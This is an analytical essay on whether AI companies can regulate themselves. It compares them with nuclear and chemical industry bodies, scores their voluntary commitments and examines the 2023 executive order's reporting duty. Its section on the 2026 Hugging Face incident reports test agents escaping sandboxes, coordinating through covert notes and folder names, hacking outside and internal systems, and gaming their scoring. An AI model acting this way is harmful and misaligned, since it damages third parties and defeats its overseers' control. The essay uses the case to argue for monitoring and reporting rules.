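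Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. Explicit threats of sanctions seemed to have the opposite effect, since facilities that volunteered without them followed through more often. A company that volunteers under threat may mainly want to remove the threat. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*, in strategy+business, reports that an earlier paper by the same researchers similarly found that self-policing helped companies with good records but probably not those with a history of violations.

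Promises alone are unlikely to reform careless companies, because the companies that most need to improve are the least likely to do so. Relying on threats alone is also unwise. Ruvinsky writes in *Virtue or Else* that regulators' "watchful eyes" matter more than their "shaking fists", though one expert quoted there adds that big penalties do improve compliance with the law in general. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement that deters. Their study did not assign inspections at random, so some of the difference may come from which facilities the regulators chose to watch.

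### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Self-checking can also fail inside a mandatory system. Aircraft manufacturers in the United States cannot sell a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it, but the FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturers' employees. The Deepwater Horizon commission cited a form of this delegation as an example of self-policing under government oversight. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it selected and managed the employees who acted for the FAA.

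Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. In 2016 Boeing made the software more powerful and allowed it to act at low speeds. The FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not know about the change, and agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manuals. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

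A congressional investigation obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who did this checking, in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. These employees had the technical knowledge that outside inspectors often lack, but their pay and promotion depended on the company whose aircraft they were approving. Of the four parts of enforcement, detection failed. The FAA could refuse certification, and the law provided serious penalties, but neither helped while the officials didn't know what had changed.

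Defenders of delegation can reasonably point out that US passenger airlines went from February 2009 to April 2018 without a passenger dying in an accident, with delegation in place throughout. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept delegation but tightened it with a 2020 law that requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and penalises managers who interfere with them.

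The Deepwater Horizon commission describes a similar failure in finance, where companies were under less compulsion. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the danger of a fall in house prices.

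### Five conditions

Even scholars who defend self-regulation limit their claims. Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry self-regulation*, argue that it can be effective "at least in some contexts". Comparing INPO with Responsible Care suggests five conditions that may matter:

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies | 26 utilities in 2011 | About 180 members |
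| Shared reputation | Yes, after Three Mile Island | Yes, after Bhopal |
| Measurable outcomes | Radiation doses, emergency shutdowns | Toxic releases, but the codes set no targets |
| Power to expel | Suspension, with insurance at risk | On paper only |
| Credible public regulator | The NRC can close a plant | No agency stood behind the codes |

The two cases differ in too many ways to show which condition mattered most. A shared reputation was clearly not enough, since the chemical industry had one too. Short and Toffel's results support the view that a regulator is important, and the 737 MAX case suggests that the regulator must also be able to check for itself. In the Tuck School article, King lists outside coercion, impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules among the features that successful programmes share.

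Self-regulation is easier when an industry has few companies, as frontier AI does for now. About a dozen companies have published safety frameworks, fewer than half the number of utilities in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). But the projected growth in the number of very large models may change that. Anyone can also copy published model weights, whereas running a nuclear plant in the United States takes a physical reactor and federal permission. And all of INPO's original members answered to one government, while several leading AI developers are Chinese.

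AI companies share a reputation to some extent, as the joint statement by employees of rival companies after the Hugging Face hack suggests. But an AI company can also gain from a rival's accident, because customers can switch to its model the same day. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, says nuclear power had three advantages. Utilities served separate regions and so competed less, they used essentially identical technology, and they had no trade secrets to protect. Frontier AI has none of these advantages. An Anthropic engineer who inspected OpenAI, for example, would see the trade secrets OpenAI most wants to keep from Anthropic. The Deepwater Horizon commission raised the same problem for offshore oil, which is closer to AI in this respect than nuclear power is. AI companies would probably need inspectors from outside the industry, who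 would be harder to find.

A shared reputation can also tempt companies to improve their image instead of their safety. King and Lenox point out that overfishing hurts the fishermen themselves, whereas pollution hurt chemical companies mainly through public opinion, which a trade association can try to change directly. A survey experiment on plastic packaging by researchers at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) found that public support for strict laws depended more on how many companies joined a voluntary pledge than on how much they promised. If people react to AI in the same way, a weak pledge that every developer signs could do more to prevent legislation than a demanding pledge that only half of them sign.

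AI is probably weakest on **measurable outcomes**. A nuclear plant records radiation levels and shutdowns all year, and these figures reveal poor management long before a meltdown. AI developers can count security breaches and failed safety tests, but nobody yet knows how well such figures predict a catastrophe. AI also changes too fast for the timetable of INPO, the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body. In the two years between inspections, a reactor changes little, while AI goes through several new generations of models. However, AI developers can copy a model and test the copy to destruction, which no utility can do with a reactor.

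An AI company loses little by staying out of the Frontier Model Forum, whereas expulsion from INPO would threaten a nuclear utility's insurance. An AI industry body could have similar power over its members if insurers, large customers or government buyers required membership. It would also need protection from antitrust law, which King and Lenox say often limits how far a trade association can punish its members.

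**A credible public regulator.** No US agency has powers over AI like those of the NRC, which licenses every reactor and keeps its own inspectors at the plants. The export controls on Anthropic's models gave developers a reason to fear the government. But Short and Toffel's results suggest that companies keep their promises when regulators watch them closely, and an occasional drastic order involves little monitoring. Routine inspection might therefore make developers' existing promises more reliable, even before Congress agreed on large penalties. Without a regulator that could act on its findings, an AI version of INPO could only send letters to a developer with problems as serious as Peach Bottom's.

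## Have AI companies kept their voluntary promises?

Sixteen companies made the 2023 commitments: seven in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, they promised to:

1. red-team new models for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, using both staff and outsiders
2. share information about risks with other companies and governments
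3. protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal staff
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. help people recognise AI-generated images and sound, for example with watermarks
6. publish reports on what new models can do, where they fail and how the company tested them
7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

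The promises to red-team models and publish reports apply only to major public releases of models more powerful than the company's current best, so they leave out most of what a company does with a model it keeps for its own use. The companies intended to keep all eight promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they split the promise on model weights into three: whether the company described its security for the weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to staff who needed it. A company earned a point only if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately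 scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which also helps them promote their products. Far fewer scored on the more demanding indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every danger on the White House's list. They were also the only two to show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

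Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google met one. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores work out at 17%.)

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Apart from the promise to publish reports, the companies had not agreed to tell the public how they kept their promises, and they have good reason not to reveal their defences to thieves. The promise about model weights also hardly applies to several of the companies, which mostly don't develop models. But the need for secrecy can't excuse every zero, because at least one company published evidence for each of the three indicators.

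The scores can also overstate how well a company kept its promises. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no images or sound got full marks by default. Among the eight that do make them, the average was 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions undermined those steps. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

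The scores don't measure the effect of the promises. OpenAI and Anthropic might have red-teamed their models without promising to. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed in September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were a better fit for the July group's business practices. To measure an effect, researchers would need scores from before July 2023 or a group of similar companies that never signed. King and Lenox had both when they studied the chemical industry, because the law made factories report their pollution. Nobody has comparable records for AI companies, so the study by Wang and colleagues is stronger evidence that outsiders couldn't check the promises than that companies broke them.

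### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more specific set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state the level at which the company would consider a model's risks intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

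About ten of the sixteen companies had published something by the deadline. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had frameworks. xAI published a draft as the Paris summit opened, then missed its own date for the final version, which came out in August 2025. Mistral had published nothing comparable. Overall, the companies did better on this commitment than on most of those from 2023, and the deadline may have helped, since anyone could see who had missed it.

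The quality of the frameworks is harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades the leading companies. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The grades depend on what the panel thinks a company should do, so a company can get a poor grade without breaking a promise.

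### How companies rewrite their frameworks

Because each company writes its own framework, it can revise a commitment instead of breaking it. OpenAI had previously said that it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025), but its revised framework of April 2025 said it would consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger. This change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk left over after safeguards. OpenAI also stopped assessing political persuasion under the framework, saying it would address it through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models.

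OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would publicly acknowledge any such change. The Decoder reports that OpenAI would do this only "provided that overall risk levels do not increase". Fortune interpreted the policy more broadly, as a willingness to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

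Other companies have written similar exceptions. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It said it would then admit how high the overall risk had become and press the US government to regulate. Google wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures it described might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

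The argument for these exceptions is serious, because withholding a model prevents little harm if people can already get the same dangerous help from a rival's model. But the exceptions also let one careless company lower everybody's standards. A company under commercial pressure has to decide whether an exception applies, and it has an obvious interest in concluding that its rival's safeguards are worse and that relaxing its own would not add to the risk.

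Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment, quoted by PC Gamer, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Dropping the commitment is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic promised in Seoul, although the promises made there let each company decide which risks are intolerable.

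*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical blog post by thezvi, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks it was a mistake to make specific commitments and prefers aspirational goals. Anthropic was concerned that blindly following the old principle while others raced ahead would not make the world safer. That may be true, but we should expect this kind of retreat if the race argument is right.

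The new policy added some outside scrutiny in return. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, provides for published risk reports and sets rules for choosing external reviewers and giving them access. It also has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

Legal duties have begun to limit how far companies can loosen their frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with Californian and European requirements. It also kept its older framework, which it says includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", though it can still drop those extra practices at any time.

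### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is an AI model that carries out a long task by itself, for instance by writing and running code. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks in which an agent had to break into software and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

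The agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with each other, but they shared an internal service called Artifactory, from which they could install software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to leave notes for each other there and to reach the internet through it. Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes.

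METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but they believed the scoring software would also check how they had obtained them, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about the scoring. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

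OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords for other software, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). OpenAI says customer data was not affected.

The attack came after two months of smaller incidents, which OpenAI set out in a technical report:

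| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note asking other agents for help | No recorded response |
| Late May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | One team saw an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory | On-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
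| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Took it offline and closed the security holes they had found |
| 7–8 July | Built a new message board and got back online | Restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–21 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems | Noticed, stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and went public |

Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story. The Times saw the messages. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said OpenAI then added no security measures. OpenAI's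 spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story.

In a similar complaint from 2024, three people told a newspaper that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush tests of GPT-4 Omni to meet a May launch date, according to the newspaper's report, which the Sun Journal carried. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had promised the White House rigorous testing. Both complaints were about how carefully the company ran its tests, which a checklist of promises would miss because the tests did go ahead.

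It is hard to say that OpenAI broke any of the 2023 commitments in the Hugging Face incident. The model that drove most of the attack was for internal use only, so the promises about public releases did not apply to it. The promise on model weights covers theft and unauthorised release, not what a model might do during testing. The companies had also promised to test their models' hacking abilities. OpenAI had the highest score in Wang and colleagues' study and was among the top three on protecting weights. But its score was based on what it had published by 2024, which gave very little indication of how it would contain a far more capable model in 2026.

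OpenAI's framework came closer to covering the danger because it requires safeguards during development, not only before release, once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability. AI safety experts thought the attack showed that OpenAI's models had reached this level in cybersecurity, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. But OpenAI decides when a model counts as Critical, and a company may discover that a model has reached that level only when the model uses the capability.

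### What a rule could have prevented

No rule could have listed the software flaws the agents used, because several were unknown even to the companies that made the software. On the second message board, the agents passed messages in the names of folders, which few lawmakers would have thought of.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's disclosure, argues that the exact events were hard to predict but that the models' ability to carry out such an attack was no surprise. Several tests had already shown that leading models could find new flaws and combine them to break into realistic networks. The UK's AI Security Institute had also described a model that was accidentally given an impossible hacking task and tried to get into the system running the test. The risk of giving a capable model an impossible task in a leaky sandbox was therefore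 known before July.

Monitoring is the clearest case for a rule. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, and used it on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little generous, because the company improved its monitoring with hindsight. Even so, a rule requiring companies to monitor every internal run of their most capable models would have had a good chance of stopping the attack, without anyone having to predict how it would happen.

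OpenAI found that its models can be over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym when they run with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. But if the law required those protections in every test, developers couldn't measure what a model can do without them, which they need to know in case someone steals the model or gets around its safeguards. A better rule would require strong isolation and monitoring whenever a developer turns the other safeguards off.

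OpenAI also had chances to stop the test. The staff who investigated on 27 June found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network, yet they advised that the test could continue. When Artifactory failed a week later, those leading the response did not know how significant the message board was. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the activity behind any of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A law could require every developer to have such a procedure, though it could not guarantee that tired staff would recognise a severe alert.

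A duty to report might have brought in outside scrutiny. If the law had required developers to tell a regulator within three days when an agent breaks out of its sandbox, the regulator would have heard about the 27 June discovery by 30 June, eleven days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This would have helped only if OpenAI's staff had realised that the event was reportable, and if the regulator had understood the report and had the power to halt the test. *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, by the blogger linch, proposes mandatory incident reports, outside auditors for internal use of models, and compulsory logs for untested models.

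Defenders of self-regulation can answer that OpenAI fixed much of this within weeks, faster than any legislature could have acted. It now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which its most capable models use software tools. But it made these changes after the damage was done, and they apply only to OpenAI. Sabin reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. The case for a common rule is stronger when several competitors make a similar mistake than when only one does. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident.

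### What companies have disclosed voluntarily

Much of what the public knows about these failures comes from the companies themselves. Frontier developers published system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and test results, before any US law required them to. In Wang and colleagues' study, every company except Apple also published a description of uses its models were unsuitable for. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models, which exposed the companies to findings they could not fully control.

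OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident is unusually frank. The company disclosed that its staff saw the message board in May and let the test continue in June, and admitted that it should have responded earlier. It also disclosed that its training may have taught the models to cheat. In one case, an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received a reward. These details help competitors avoid the same mistakes and help people who want to sue OpenAI.

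The company also accepted delays, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It invited METR and Redwood Research to work at its offices for six days in total and gave them more than a thousand full transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its experiments. It called the exercise an excellent precedent and has since also assessed Anthropic.

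OpenAI still set the terms of the investigation, which covered only 26 June to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI itself and how the company had investigated. METR could explain why the agents attacked, but it did not examine why managers had missed the warnings. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where it noted otherwise. It also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions.

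It is also unclear how voluntary the first disclosure was. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. linch suspects that OpenAI went public because it had little choice. OpenAI's timeline also fits a more favourable reading, because the company made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it publicly the next day. As far as is known, no victim had announced Anthropic's or Meta's incidents before the companies disclosed them, but the whole industry was already under scrutiny by then.

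This kind of openness depends partly on employees willing to press for it. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, and they fear it may break a recent safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information and stands by the commitment.

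## What could the October 2023 executive order enforce?

OpenAI largely chose what to tell the public about the Hugging Face incident. The 2023 order had tried to take that kind of choice away from developers, at least in their dealings with the federal government, by requiring them to tell the Department of Commerce about their largest models.

The order set no safety standard for AI models, created no clear duty to test them, and gave no official the power to stop one. Some news coverage made it sound stronger. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) reported that a federal agency would set the safety tests that companies "must undertake" before releasing AI systems, but the order contained no such rule. Section 4.2 did put a legal duty on companies, and it relied on a statute with criminal penalties.

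### Instructions to agencies

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president can generally impose new duties on private companies only by using a power Congress has already granted, so most of the 2023 order told government agencies what to do.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to write guidelines on developing and red-teaming AI. The guidelines were meant to promote "consensus industry standards". NIST develops technical standards but does not police companies, which were free to ignore the guidelines. The Department of Energy also had 270 days to plan tools for testing whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

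A few instructions could have led to binding rules later. The order told agencies that oversee critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, to take steps towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory for the companies that run it. Commerce also had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Neither instruction would have set a standard for the frontier developers' own models. The order also couldn't command independent regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and only encouraged them to help.

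### Section 4.2, step by step

Section 4.2 gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or had shown an intent to. The order defined these models mainly by what they could do. They had to have tens of billions of parameters, work across a wide range of contexts, and perform well at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws, and escaping human control through deception. A model with safeguards could still meet the definition, so a developer couldn't avoid reporting by training a dangerous model to refuse dangerous requests.

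A company may not know what a model can do until it has trained and tested it, which makes it hard to base a reporting duty on ability. The order therefore used the amount of computation in training, which a company can estimate before it starts. The thresholds were 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models, and were to apply until Commerce set its own conditions.

Each company had to report on:

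- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

Anyone with a computing cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report its location and computing power. A cluster at this threshold would perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days at full speed, or in about five weeks at a third of that speed. The government would therefore have known from these reports who was able to train a reportable model, even if they hadn't said they planned to.

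The order required companies to report how a model had performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, but it didn't explicitly require them to run those tests. Until the guidance existed, a company only had to hand over the results of any tests it had already run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself. NIST's guidance would arguably have forced companies to run the tests eventually, since they couldn't otherwise report the results. But when Commerce drafted a permanent reporting rule in 2024, it left out the reference to NIST's guidance and asked only about "relevant" red-teaming.

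The order gave officials no way to delay the release of a dangerous model. A developer could have reported that its new model gave real help to people trying to make a biological weapon, then released it the next day without breaching section 4.2. Officials would at least have known about the danger, and could have warned other agencies or looked for another law to use.

### Did any model cross the threshold?

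Probably no model on the market crossed the order's general threshold of 10²⁶ operations while the order was in force. In September 2024, Commerce wrote that this was more than "all or virtually all models in use" had needed. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3 as the first model in its data to exceed that figure. Grok-3 came out in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked the order.

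Some companies may still have had to report. The duty covered planned and current training, and companies train a model well before they release it. xAI very probably did at least part of Grok-3's training before the revocation, so it may have owed the government a report. Epoch AI also counts only models that the public knows about. The reports were confidential, so outsiders can't check who filed one. Commerce publicly estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

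The biological threshold was much easier to cross. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein sequence model, had been trained with about six times the threshold amount of computation, but researchers in China had trained it in the first half of 2023, before the order existed. More than a dozen other biological models were within a factor of ten of the threshold, and the computation used to train such models was growing about eight- to tenfold a year. In June 2024, while the order was in force, the American start-up EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model it had trained with about 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold.

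The biological threshold also had a gap because it applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so a general model could learn from the same data without triggering it. Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica-120B, a language model trained with more than 10²³ operations, mostly on text but partly on protein databases. Epoch AI estimates that a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could learn from all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences and still not be reportable, because they would make up less than half of its training data.

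### What the Defense Production Act allows

Section 4.2 of the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to ensure that industry could supply the military. The act's best-known powers let the president put government orders ahead of private ones and subsidise production. The order used the act's lesser-known power to gather information.

The U.S. Code section *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* lets the president demand reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony from anyone, as far as this is necessary to administer the Defense Production Act. The government must first define the purpose of its inquiry and make sure that no official source already has adequate data. Presidents have delegated the power to the Commerce Department, where the Bureau of Industry and Security uses it to survey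 industries that matter for defence. In principle, the bureau's officials could have gone to a developer's offices and compared its records with its report, which nobody had the right to do under the 2023 voluntary commitments.

The Bureau of Industry and Security can send back an incomplete survey answer, and it treats an answer as inadequate if the company gives only totals where the survey asked for details. If the company still doesn't comply, the bureau can issue a subpoena, and the government can ask a federal court to enforce it. A company that defies the court risks punishment for contempt. A confidentiality agreement with a customer doesn't excuse a company from answering. However, the bureau may exempt a company that has been in business for less than a year, which could be a serious gap because AI start-ups grow so fast.

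Wilfully failing to report is a crime under the Act, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress last raised the maximum fine in 1992, from $1,000. General federal sentencing law may allow a larger fine against a company, but even many times $10,000 would mean little to a frontier developer. The prison term is a more serious threat because it applies to people. But prosecutors would have to prove that someone had acted wilfully, so a careless report would probably go unpunished. The penalty also applies only to failing to report, so a company that truthfully reported weak security for its model weights would have done what section 4.2 required.

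The Act bars officials from publishing confidential information from a survey unless the government decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence, and the bureau treats all survey answers as confidential. An official who wilfully leaks this information faces the same maximum penalty as a company that wilfully withholds it. Confidentiality makes sense for reports on how a company guards its model weights, since a thief could use them. But customers, investors and independent researchers learned nothing from the reports, so a careful company still couldn't use them to win business from a careless one.

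### Could the Act support the reporting duty?

Commerce made its legal case in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It argued that makers of aircraft, missiles and satellites already used AI, and that American defence companies would need the most capable models to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know who was building such models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could sabotage them. It also had to prepare for adversaries who might use them to develop weapons.

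The argument is strongest on reliability, because an army that depends on a model has an obvious interest in how the developer tested it. It is weaker when the concern is a terrorist using a commercial chatbot, but the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so the text gives some support for covering that case too.

In *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), Mehra, then a law student at Yale, argues that the order went beyond the Defense Production Act. Mehra concedes that the Act's power to gather information is worded broadly, but the president can use it only to administer the Act. In Mehra's view, the Act exists to secure supplies the country needs for its defence, and AI was not in short supply. Mehra thinks the reports required by the order were really meant to prepare for future regulation. A court might also have applied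 the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find a power of great economic or political significance in a statute unless Congress clearly granted it.

This argument is weaker where Mehra claims that the reporting duty served vague social aims. The passages Mehra quotes as support, about discrimination, labelling AI-generated content and the displacement of workers, come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. Section 4.2 itself refers to national defence and critical infrastructure, and the tests it mentions are mostly about weapons, hacking and loss of control.

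The economic burden also looks small. The bureau estimated that all the new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting, which would cost $1 million a year at $200 an hour. The bureau had a reason to keep its estimate low. Mehra argues that compliance might also delay products, but section 4.2 did not make companies wait for anything before releasing a model.

The duty's open-ended length was harder to defend. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the government had mostly used this power for one-off industry surveys. The government last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. The order required reports for as long as a company kept building large models. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately"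 into the lives of business owners and workers. His objection had no legal force, but it shows that discomfort with the power is neither new nor confined to AI companies.

Even so, the memorandum calls the objections critics had publicly raised by then "legally dubious". One was that AI was not a national emergency. The Act doesn't require an emergency, because its wording, which Mehra quotes, also covers defence needs in "peacetime".

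Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that the Act could be a stable basis for compulsory vetting of AI models. They are mainly concerned about the government forcing a company to hand over the model itself for testing, whereas section 4.2 required information about the model. The Act expressly mentions reports and records, so the 2023 reporting duty probably had a stronger legal basis than mandatory testing would have had. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order.

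A president who wanted to stop a model would have had to stretch the Act much further. The Institute for Law & AI describes one theoretical route, in which the government would use its power to allocate scarce materials and give AI chips only to companies that met safety conditions. It could also order other companies to put different work first. The memorandum calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act, and no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

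The Act could also reduce the antitrust risk that discourages AI companies from agreeing to slow down together. It gives companies a defence against antitrust lawsuits over actions they take under a voluntary agreement that the president has approved to help national defence. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that such an agreement could cover shared safety standards or even a common pause. Section 4.2 of the order did not use this power.

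The dispute is partly about the Act itself. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that administrations of both parties have subsidised favoured industries under an ever-expanding definition of national defence. Supporters of AI regulation see this breadth as an opportunity, and the Center for American Progress lists the Act among the existing powers the White House could use to address AI. A court that accepted a broad reading for AI reports might have to accept it for less popular purposes too.

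The Act is also temporary. Congress extended it to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). Trump invoked it again that October to boost oil production (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). The power to gather information lasts for two years after the Act lapses, but a permanent reporting duty would depend on Congress continuing to renew the Act.

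### From the first survey to revocation

Commerce had 90 days to meet its first deadline. On 26 January 2024, two days early, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told an audience at Stanford that companies would have to give the government information about their safety testing.

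The public learned very little about the survey. The White House announced that month that Commerce had begun to require reports, but months later the Institute for Law & AI could find no published details of what companies had to report. The proposed rule of 11 September 2024 gave the survey's date, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) concluded that the White House announcement had apparently referred to this survey.

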